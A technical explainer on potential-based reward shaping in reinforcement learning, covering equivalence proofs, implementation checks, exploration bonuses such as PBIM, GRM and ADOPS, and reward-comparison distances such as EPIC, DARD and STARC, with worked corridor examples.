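Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping, while the other instead starts with each Q-value higher by the state's potential, Φ(s). Wiewiora proved by induction that, given the same experiences, both learners make the same changes to their tables.

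The first forward step in the corridor shows why. If the shaped learner starts with a table of zeros, it receives a reward of 0.45 and its estimate for cell 1 is zero. The other learner receives no reward, but its estimate for cell 1 starts at 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting. Both therefore raise their estimate for the step by the same amount. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that uses only the differences between actions will choose the same way with either table. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, and the usual ways of adding random exploration to that.

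In this setting, potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the agent's initial value estimates, and Wiewiora recommends writing those estimates directly into the table. Wrong estimates don't change the optimal policy, but they can slow learning. If they are too low, the time needed to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, the growth stays polynomial if the estimates are too high. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks without qualification, since a network can't adjust one value without changing others.

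The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which in the corridor is 0.9 for cell 0, 1 for cell 1 and 0 for the goal. Both correct steps then earn a shaped reward of 0. Staying in cell 0 earns −0.09, staying in cell 1 earns −0.1 and turning back earns −0.19, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would go straight to the goal.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that this advice is circular, because a designer who knows the optimal values has already solved the task. The paper instead proposes potentials based on the agent's own evolving estimates of those values. A designer can also calculate a rough potential by hand. For a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

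Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, learn potentials from recorded behaviour. Ordinary value estimates can be biased here because whoever produced the recordings may have had better sensors than the new agent. Juliani et al. therefore use an estimated upper bound on each state's optimal value as its potential. They report consistent improvements over training without shaping in simulated robot tasks with missing sensor readings. The certificate suits this use because errors in the recordings can make a potential less helpful but can't make a different policy optimal.

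### Checking the code

The theorem and its conditions give a short procedure for inspecting a shaping before training.

1. Find every place where the code adds reward, and check that each addition is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with a potential that depends only on the state. Multiplying the whole difference by a constant is harmless, since it only rescales the potential. Clipping is not. If an engineer replaces negative shaping rewards with zero in the repaired corridor, looping returns 2.37 and the straight walk 1.35.
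2. Check that the shaping and the learner use the same γ. If the shaping uses 1 instead, every step pays an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′). In the corridor, any potential above 1 in cell 1 would then make waiting there better than finishing.
3. List every way in which an episode can end, including failures and time limits, and check the potential at each.
4. Trace when the potentials change. The value used on arrival must match the value used at the next departure, and any code that replays old experience must recompute both terms or neither.

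Summing the discounted shaping rewards over a recorded episode can catch many mistakes that a reader of the code would miss. If the episode ends with a potential of zero, the sum should equal −Φ(s₀), and any difference beyond rounding error means that the implementation departs from the theorem. A match is evidence only about the paths in the recording, so this check doesn't replace reading the code.

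### What happens in practice

Certified shaping leaves every fault in the task reward in place. A delivery agent rewarded only for arriving still leaves the parcel behind, and a boat rewarded by the game's score still benefits from circling in the lagoon.

The certificate doesn't guarantee faster learning either. With some algorithms, the cancellation that prevents exploitation also removes the benefit of shaping. If an algorithm judges an action by the complete return that follows it, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from that return whichever action the agent took, so the comparison between actions is unchanged. Shaping helps mainly when the algorithm relies on the next few rewards and on value estimates it is still learning.

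Grześ describes a similar effect in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and plans with it. R-max explores by treating any action it hasn't tried enough as leading to an imaginary, very valuable state. If unknown states have zero potential, shaping doesn't change its plans, however informative the other potentials are. To guide exploration, the designer must give unknown states positive potentials and let the leftover term influence the plan.

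Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a harder problem in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023). They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a chosen height and moving its legs symmetrically. They compared adding these rewards directly, adding them as potentials, and leaving them out. They judged every version by the baseline reward alone to keep the comparison fair.

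The potentials made training only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to the choice of weights and therefore easier to tune. We would expect this from the theory, because multiplying a potential by ten moves every policy's return by the same amount, whereas doing so to a direct bonus can change which policy is best.

Jeon and colleagues' experiment departed from the certified form by using γ = 1 in the shaping and 0.99 in the learner, because they found that discounting the potentials could make learning unstable. They acknowledged that this gave up policy invariance. Part of the difficulty is that discounting can penalise slow progress. The robot's controller acts 100 times a second, so its posture changes little between steps. If a potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905, the correct shaping reward penalises the improvement slightly: 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900 ≈ −0.004.

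Because the shaping used γ = 1, the robot received a bonus at each step, equal to 1% of its potential, that never cancelled out. By the published formulas, this bonus is at most 0.06, compared with up to 15 for following the commanded speed and turning rate. This is a small departure from the theorem, so the result is reasonable evidence about potentials in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the robot's final policy.

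Müller and Kudenko, in work that Bahrpeyma reviews, found that adding a constant to every potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, even though the constant shifts every return equally and so shouldn't matter in theory. A designer who has certified a shaping from its form still needs trial runs to choose a good offset and scale.

### Potentials from a language model

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes getting the potentials from a language model. The model divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and then unlocking a door, and scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this score times a constant c. Other systems, such as Eureka and Text2Reward, have a language model write the reward code itself, so a mistake by the model can change the best policy. Hounwanou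 and colleagues argue that with potentials, a mistaken score can only slow learning.

Their formula doesn't quite support this claim, because it uses the old subgoal for both terms of each step. When the agent picks up the key, the code adds a high score for having the key. At the next step, it subtracts only the low score that the same state gets for unlocking the door. The difference remains in the return as a bonus for completing a subgoal, and a large enough bonus could make a slower route with more subgoals optimal. Scoring the arrival state against the new subgoal would make the two scores cancel.

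The final state causes a second problem. Hounwanou and colleagues checked the theorem numerically on a three-state task, where the best policy reaches the final state in two steps and returns 0.9. If the potential is 0 at the final state and 1 everywhere else, the shaped return should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. They report 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the final state evidently kept its potential of 1.

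The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, even when the potentials were 10 to 20 times the task reward. A potential of −5 at the end and 0 elsewhere would have changed it, because finishing would return −3.15 while avoiding the end forever would return at least −1. The language model's scores can't be negative, but in a task with several possible endings, a high score for a bad ending would recreate Grześ's two-goal example.

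A language model may also score the same state differently each time. The code should therefore store the score when the agent enters a state and reuse it when the agent leaves, so that the two terms match.

Hounwanou and colleagues also ran a pilot in a small grid world with a key and a door. They switched the shaping off (c = 0) because scoring every step would have needed about two language-model calls per step, and training would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent with language-model subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and an ordinary agent in 28.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals from three runs each. The agent with subgoals stayed on its first one throughout because the program that checked for completed subgoals never matched the model's wording. Whether potentials from a language model speed up learning in this system is still untested.

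## Can exploration bonuses that depend on history be certified?

A designer who doesn't know where the task reward lies can't easily write a useful potential. Many designers instead encourage exploration with a bonus for reaching states the agent has rarely visited or observing something it failed to predict. Researchers call these bonuses intrinsic motivation.

The classic theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover exploration bonuses that depend on history, because it requires a potential that depends only on the state. Suppose an agent earns 1/n for its nth visit to a cell. A step into the cell earns 1 the first time and ½ the second time, so no fixed score for each cell can produce both bonuses. A bonus for prediction error also depends on the network that makes the predictions, which changes throughout training. Newer proofs cover most bonuses of this kind, but in a hard Atari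 game, agents learned worse with some of the certified versions than with the plain bonus.

### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction error should fade as the agent learns how a place behaves. It never fades in front of the randomly changing television mentioned earlier, because experience can't make the images predictable, so the agent can earn more by watching forever than by doing its task. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by putting such a television in a simulated maze. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a project to train an agent to play Pokémon, where the game's own noisy images of bushes caused a version of the same problem.

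Lidayan and colleagues reproduced the failure in a row of eight states, S0 to S7. The agent starts at S0, has eight steps, and gets a task reward only at S7. In S1 and S2 it can also watch television, which moves it at random to one of those two states. A simple model predicts each next state from the transitions seen so far. It predicts an ordinary move correctly after seeing it once, but it is wrong about the television half the time, however long the agent watches. At the lowest bonus weight that reliably trapped the agent, each wrong prediction earned a bonus of 2, so watching earned an average of 1 per step. The trapped agent collected almost no task reward.

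Random network distillation (RND) uses a different kind of prediction, which helps only partly. It rewards the agent with the error of a network trained to reproduce a fixed random network's output for the current state. The bonus for a few repeated images soon fades, but a television with endless new images would still trap the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, agents trained with RND also tend to seek out risky situations. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this behavior, called "dancing with skulls", as a version of the television problem.

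### Learning as a decision process

Lidayan and colleagues bring history into the theory by making it part of the state. In their framework, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a state consists of the current physical state and all earlier physical states, actions and rewards. The agent begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each task it might be facing. A policy in this larger process chooses actions based on the whole history, so it is a learning algorithm. The best policy has the highest expected return, including the reward it earns while learning.

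In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. Eating the weed earns 21 per step. A nearby bush has food with probability 0.1, in which case eating there earns 150 per step, and otherwise it earns nothing. Each move between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed returns 420. A learner that compares fixed plans estimates that moving to the bush permanently would return only 280, so it stays. But trying the bush and going back if it has no food would return about 600.

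Information about the bush is valuable because it changes what the caterpillar does next. Many learning algorithms ignore this value, and an exploration bonus can make up for that. A random television image never helps the agent earn more reward, so a bonus for watching it gives the agent credit for information that has no value.

A potential in this framework can score the history instead of the physical state. If hₜ is the history at step t, the shaping reward is

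F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

For example, φ might be the number of different states the agent has visited. A step into a new state then always earns γ more than a step into a familiar one.

### A guarantee for algorithms and a guarantee for policies

Over an agent's whole lifetime, these potentials cancel, as in the classic proof, and leave −φ(h₀), which is the same for every learning algorithm. The algorithm with the best shaped return therefore also has the best task return, and near-optimal algorithms stay near-optimal. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any bonus without this form favours the wrong algorithm in some setting.

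An algorithm that plans only k steps ahead falls short of the best task return by at most 2γᵏ(φₘₐₓ + Rₘₐₓγ/(1 − γ)), where φₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ are the largest absolute values of the potential and the task reward. If both are 1 and γ = 0.9, planning 50 steps ahead limits the shortfall to about 0.1.

This guarantee suits meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. Ordinary training searches for a policy with a high return in each episode, while the agent's history carries over from one episode to the next. This means that when an episode ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺφ(history at the end) can favour the wrong policy, as it can with classic potentials.

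Raw prediction error fails as a potential because the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose φ is 1 in front of a television showing random images and 0 elsewhere. In an eight-step episode with γ = 0.95, an agent that finishes at the television keeps a bonus of 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. The potential falls again when the agent looks away, so the agent can earn the same bonus in every later episode.

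For ordinary training, Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that never decreases and has an upper bound. The first condition prevents the agent from undoing a gain and earning it again, and the second ensures that the remaining gains eventually become negligible. A count of different images seen would never decrease, but with an endless supply of new images it would have no upper bound, and the agent could earn extra reward in every episode by watching them. When a potential meets both conditions, for any tolerance ε there is a point in training after which the best policy for the shaped reward has a task return less than ε below the best possible.

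The theorem doesn't establish when that point comes, so a training run may end before it. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once φ has settled at c, the shaping reward at every step is −(1 − γ)c. With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, that is a penalty of 0.1 per step, which an agent could avoid by ending its episodes early. The code must therefore add the shaping rewards for all the missing steps when an episode ends early.

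### Bandits, levers and a car

Lidayan and colleagues used a bandit problem to test the guarantee for algorithms. The agent has ten pulls to divide between two arms. One arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Regret is the expected payout lost by not always pulling the better arm, so random pulling has a regret of 4. Early in training, the agents switched arms too often, so the researchers set φ to the number of pulls on whichever arm had paid out first.

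Across ten runs, regret fell faster with this shaping than without it, and training still converged to the optimal strategy. When the pull count was added directly to the reward as a bonus, agents kept pulling the first arm that won, even if it was the bad arm, and never reached the optimal regret. That bonus was very large, since the fifth pull on the favoured arm earned 5, while a payout was worth 1. A smaller bonus might have been harmless, but the designer would have had to find the right size.

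In an ordinary training experiment, an agent had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, and φ was the number of different levers tried. Over 32 runs, agents with this shaping tried more levers on average than agents without it, and still settled on the rewarded lever. Once an agent has tried all 100, the shaping at γ = 0.9 subtracts 10 from the reward for every pull, so it can't favour any lever. With a bonus for varied recent pulls, agents kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

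In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three rewards based on the car's displacement from the lowest point, with ten runs of each.

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current displacement, paid directly | The car goes further early in training but later learns to avoid the flag |
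| Current displacement as a classic potential | The car doesn't learn to avoid the flag, but the shaping doesn't help it learn |
| Largest displacement so far as a history potential | The car learns to reach the flag sooner |

The direct bonus was four times the car's distance from the lowest point, so at any step spent more than 0.25 from that point, the bonus exceeded the step penalty of 1. The classic potential may have failed to help because it penalised the car for rolling back down, which the car has to do. The largest displacement so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back, and the width of the track keeps it bounded.

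They also repaired the curiosity bonus for the row with the television by splitting it into two potentials. One is a fixed model's prediction error at each state, and the other is the learned model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. Over 20 runs, agents with the repaired bonus didn't get stuck, and they found the reward at S7 sooner than agents without a bonus.

However, the researchers chose the fixed model's errors by hand: 0 at S0, 1 at S1 to S3, and 3 from S4 onwards. These errors already point towards the reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the repaired bonus is safe, but gives little evidence of how well it would guide exploration in an unfamiliar task.

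### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its exploration bonus during an episode and then take it back at the end. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), leaves each bonus Fₜ unchanged until the last step of an N-step episode. On that step the agent receives

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

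Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting between each bonus and its later deduction. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of three, the deduction on the third step is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 = 2.35. Discounted to the first step, this is worth 1.9, the same as the two bonuses (1 + 0.9). The agent therefore gains no net bonus from watching television, however long it watches.

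The proof requires episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on later actions. It covers visit counts, prediction error and RND, but not empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next. Since every policy's bonuses add up to zero over an episode, PBIM leaves the order of all policies unchanged, which is the strongest of the four guarantees described earlier. Lidayan and colleagues object that cancelling the bonuses at the end of an episode is unsuitable for rewarding information, because the agent can still use that information in the next episode.

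Cancelling bonuses with a large penalty at the end of an episode can also mislead an agent. If the bonuses are positive, the agent may learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Normalised PBIM reduces this effect by first subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

Generalised reward matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in the second 2024 paper, lets the designer choose when the agent repays. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that falls due at step t:

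F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ, summed over all i up to t.

The shares of each bonus that are subtracted from the agent's reward must add up to 1, and none can be subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. PBIM is the special case that subtracts every bonus on the last step. The experiments subtracted each bonus D steps after the agent received it, or at the end of the episode if that came sooner.

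Forbes and colleagues prove that every GRM reward is potential-based in a broad sense. They also claim that GRM can reproduce every potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policies. This claim needs a small qualification, because GRM rewards always total zero over an episode, while classic shaping totals −Φ(s₀).

The methods were compared in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned a bonus of α/n for its nth visit to a position in the same episode, with separate counts for when it held the key. In the setting with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step before collecting the goal's reward of 1 reduces its discounted value by at most 0.005, while a second visit to a cell earns 0.0125, so the plain bonus encourages the agent to delay reaching the goal.

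| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, not normalised | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

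PBIM without normalisation preserves the task's optimal policies, but the agent never learned to reach the goal reliably. With normalisation, the agent reached the goal but took about 13 more steps than with GRM.

In an easier setting with γ = 0.99, the plain bonus already led to a good policy after 1.46 million steps. Normalised PBIM took 1.67 million steps, and training without a bonus took 2.95 million. The researchers appear to have trained only once per setting, with 16 copies of the environment running in parallel, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

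### Correcting the bonus during training

Taking back bonuses causes much worse problems in Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, PBIM multiplies a bonus from the first step by 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 10¹⁹, before subtracting it at the end of an episode that long. When Forbes and colleagues tried PBIM on this game in the 2025 study, the agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored.

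Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), corrects a bonus only when it would change how an action compares with the agent's current policy. It relies on learned value estimates. Let V_E be the estimated task return from the current state under the current policy, and Q_E the estimated task return if the agent takes a particular action first. V_I is the estimated future bonus from the current state, and V_I(s′) the estimate from the next state. ADOPS adds one of these corrections to the bonus F, where ε is a tiny positive number:

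- If Q_E < V_E, add min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε).
- Otherwise, add max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F).

Suppose a state has a task value of V_E = 5 and a bonus value of V_I = 2, for a combined value of 7. Watching television has a task value of 4, earns a bonus of 3 and leads to further bonuses worth 1.8 after discounting. Its combined value is 8.8, so it would look better than the current policy even though it is worse for the task. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 1.8, bringing the total just below 7. For a useful action with a task value of 6 and future bonuses worth 0.5, ADOPS adds 0.5 to bring the total up to 7. If the total were already 8, ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged.

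Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS doesn't need episodes that end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions and bonus totals that differ between policies. Its proof assumes exact values and a learner that settles only on "stable" policies, which are those that can't be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. For estimated values, Forbes and colleagues argue that bounded errors leave the convergence of the underlying algorithm intact, but this doesn't prove that the best policy stays the same.

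In Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the bonus, both versions of GRM scored significantly worse than plain RND (p = 0.009 and 0.031). Each version of GRM had 10 runs, while most methods had 20. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) gradually fades the bonus to zero. In this test, the bonus reached zero by the middle of training. PIES's scores dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

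ADOPS scored significantly better than GRM and PIES. Its average was also higher than plain RND's, but the difference was not significant. Because value estimates are poor early in training, the researchers also tried phasing in the correction gradually, and this version beat plain RND (p = 0.038). The result is promising, but it comes from one game and is one of several comparisons. Halving the initial bonus made the agent learn faster still, so the size of the bonus mattered as well as the correction.

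### What survives imperfect value estimates

PBIM, GRM and history potentials calculate their rewards from recorded bonuses or histories. A wrong value estimate can't change which policy is best under these rewards, although it can stop the agent from finding that policy. For bounded, non-decreasing potentials, the guarantee also weakens gradually as the policy's shaped return falls further below the best. Late enough in training, a policy within δ of the best shaped return has a task return less than δ + ε below the best task return.

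ADOPS is more vulnerable because its value estimates help determine the reward. In the example above, suppose the agent estimates the task value of watching television as 5.2 when it is actually 4. ADOPS then treats watching as a good action and leaves its bonus unchanged, so the true combined value of watching stays at 8.8. An error slightly larger than the difference in task value between an action and the current policy is enough to make ADOPS apply the wrong correction.

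Estimates of task value are least useful before the agent has found any task reward. If every action's estimated task value is zero, ADOPS treats every action as good enough and never cuts a bonus. An agent that gets stuck watching the television from the start would therefore keep its full bonus for watching. Phasing in the correction doesn't help, because the agent begins training with the plain bonus.

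Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers, reward normalisation and learned value estimates as features of modern training under which these guarantees must still hold. Normalisation can easily break a scheme that relies on deducting each bonus later. If the code divides rewards by a running scale that doubles between a bonus and its deduction, the agent keeps half the bonus. The code should rescale the bonus first and calculate the deduction from the rescaled amount.

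For PBIM or GRM, the earlier check on recorded episodes would catch this mistake, because the discounted shaping rewards should total zero. That check doesn't work for ADOPS, whose total can legitimately differ between episodes. An engineer would instead have to test the value estimates, for example by comparing them with the task returns that agents earn after taking each action.

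## What can be computed about a candidate before training?

The corridor's plain bonus of 0.2 isn't potential-based, and the proofs for exploration bonuses don't cover it either. The same is true of many practical bonuses. A designer who knows the environment, or has good samples from it, can still calculate a lot about such a bonus before training an agent on it.

### Searching for profitable cycles

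When the bicycle circles or the corridor agent loops, it returns to where it started with more reward than before and can repeat the loop. If the designer knows every possible move, they can draw the environment as a graph, label each move with its shaped reward, and search for a cycle whose rewards add up to more than zero.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can do this. For each place, it records the highest total reward of any path ending there, and each round allows paths one step longer. The corridor has three places, so a path that never repeats a place has at most two steps. If a total still rises in the third round, the path that produced it must contain a profitable cycle. With the 0.2 bonus, the totals are as follows.

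| Longest path allowed | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 step | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 steps | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The total for cell 1 rises in the last round because the path goes forward, back and forward again. The search therefore flags the 0.2 bonus, even though the straight walk is still the best policy. The search ignores discounting, which at γ = 0.9 makes looping worth less than the straight walk.

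The warning about the 0.2 bonus is still useful because looping becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.92. The designer can identify urgent warnings by comparing the discounted return from repeating each flagged cycle forever with the best return from finishing the task. At γ = 0.9, looping gives the higher return with the 0.5 bonus but not with the 0.2 bonus.

The search should use the whole shaped reward, because penalties in the task reward can outweigh the bonuses collected in a cycle. In the undiscounted bicycle example, where every step has a penalty of 1, going forward and back earned a total reward of 1 with a bonus of 3 for each forward step, but would earn −0.5 with a bonus of 1.5.

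The search can also raise a false alarm about a certified shaping. If cell 1 has a potential of −0.5, staying there earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.05 per step, which looks like a profitable cycle. But potential-based shaping leaves the order of all policies unchanged, so the designer should first check whether the shaping has that form.

Some exploits don't involve a cycle. For example, a large potential on a bad goal can lead an agent to go there once, which ends the episode. Random environments pose a different problem, because a cycle in the graph may depend on chance outcomes that the agent can't rely on.

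### The worst agent that still scores well

Linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, can handle both cases. Return is linear in the visit counts, so a linear program can find the lowest task return among all policies that score nearly as well as possible on the shaped reward. We derived this calculation from linearity, not from a published method for checking shapings.

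Let x(s, a) be the visit count for action a in state s, μ(s) the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The counts can't be negative, and for every state they must satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where the second sum covers all states s′ and actions a′. This is the balance between leaving and arriving that makes potentials cancel. Any counts that satisfy these constraints belong to some policy. The calculation then has two steps.

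1. Find the highest possible shaped return, M, by maximising Σ x(s, a)(R + F)(s, a), where each reward is the average over the action's possible outcomes.
2. Minimise the task return, Σ x(s, a)R(s, a), subject to a shaped return of at least M − ε.

In the corridor, let w and f be the counts for waiting in cell 0 and stepping forward from it. In cell 1, let v, r and g be the counts for waiting, turning back and stepping to the goal. The constraints are

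w + f = 1 + 0.9(w + r) and v + r + g = 0.9(f + v).

The task return is g. With the 0.2 bonus, the shaped return is g + 0.2(f + g), which is at most 1.28. If ε is 0.1, the smallest possible g is 0.50, with f = 2.87, r = 2.08 and no waiting. This agent turns back from cell 1 about four times in five. Its shaped return of 1.18 is close to the maximum, but it has lost almost half of the task return.

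With the potential-based repair, shaped and task returns differ only by a constant, so the task return can't fall below 0.80. The table gives the lowest task return for several candidates.

| Shaping | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Bonus of 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential-based repair | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

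A designer who checked only the best policy would rate the first three bonuses equally. The linear program distinguishes them, but the designer has to choose ε without knowing in advance how close to the optimum a training run will get.

A larger version of the program calculates how much task return an agent could lose at any stage of training. It uses separate visit counts for an old and a new policy, and maximises the loss in task return from the old policy to the new one while requiring that the shaped return doesn't fall. For the 0.2 bonus, which we already knew made the rewards hackable, the worst loss is 0.74 out of a possible 0.9. It occurs when the old policy waits in cell 0 about two thirds of the time and otherwise heads for the goal, and the new policy loops.

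### Comparing rewards without listing every state

In a large environment, the designer may have only a sample of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Directly comparing the rewards that R and R + F assign to these transitions would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding a potential-based shaping term changes the numbers without changing how policies rank.

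Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first replaces each reward function with a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters inside the expectation stand for states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for every move out of s falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, also falls by 1, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

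EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

We can compute the EPIC distance on the corridor by treating all nine moves between cell 0, cell 1 and the goal as equally likely. Three of these moves are impossible, but we still have to assign them rewards. We assume that jumping from cell 0 to the goal earns the goal reward and one bonus, and that leaving the goal earns nothing. The distance from the task reward is then 0 for the potential-based repair, 0.07 for the 0.2 bonus and 0.16 for the 0.5 bonus. This order is sensible, but the distance grows smoothly with the bonus and doesn't show that looping becomes the best policy at a bonus of about 0.27.

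Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which here means the task return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the task rewards. K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the coverage distribution. As D shrinks to zero, so does the bound, but it can be very loose. For the 0.2 bonus in the corridor it is at least 50, although the agent has only 0.9 to lose.

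EPIC was more informative in an experiment on PointMaze, a simulated task where an agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues compared the true reward with several learned ones, then trained agents on each.

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, random and expert behaviour | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
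| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage was designed to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so on random data Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do. Mixing in expert behaviour got the agent past the wall often enough to expose the fault. A designer testing a new shaped reward doesn't know where such a spot might be.

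### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC's use of impossible moves can also distort the distance. Suppose nobody wrote a rule for a jump from cell 0 to the goal, so the code for the corridor's shaped reward, with the 0.2 bonus, returns 0 for that jump, without even the goal reward. No agent can make this jump, so the omission doesn't affect training, but it raises the EPIC distance from 0.07 to 0.53.

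Learned rewards often have this problem, since a network's output for a move it has never seen may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose more realistic moves. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses the standard form

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

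Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. DARD then uses the same correlation as EPIC. DARD's last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ need not be reachable from S′. For a step from cell 0 to cell 1, S′ might be cell 0 and S″ the goal, so the term would again include the impossible jump from cell 0 to the goal.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls. They trained a network to predict a shaped version of the true reward. Agents trained on the network's output did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward, so the distance between the two rewards should have been small. On data from random actions, EPIC gave a distance of 0.69 and DARD gave 0.03.

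In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182). But agents trained on the preference-based reward had a return of only 33, compared with 82 for those trained on the label-based reward. DARD correctly rated the label-based reward as closer, although the difference was small (0.050 against 0.064).

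DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in a learned reward can then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a robot with short time steps and a reward based on distance to its target. This kind of shaping is common, so robotics designers should be cautious about using DARD. Wulfe and colleagues also didn't prove a bound on regret.

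### Distances that track the worst loss

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Each distance is computed in three steps.

1. Replace each reward with a standard form that removes potentials and ignores how an action's reward is divided between its possible outcomes.
2. Divide the result by a measure of its size, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.
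3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy π and calculate

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state and V(s) is the return that π earns from s under the same reward R. The result is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual choice. Adding a potential lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping. Moves that the environment doesn't allow never enter the formula.

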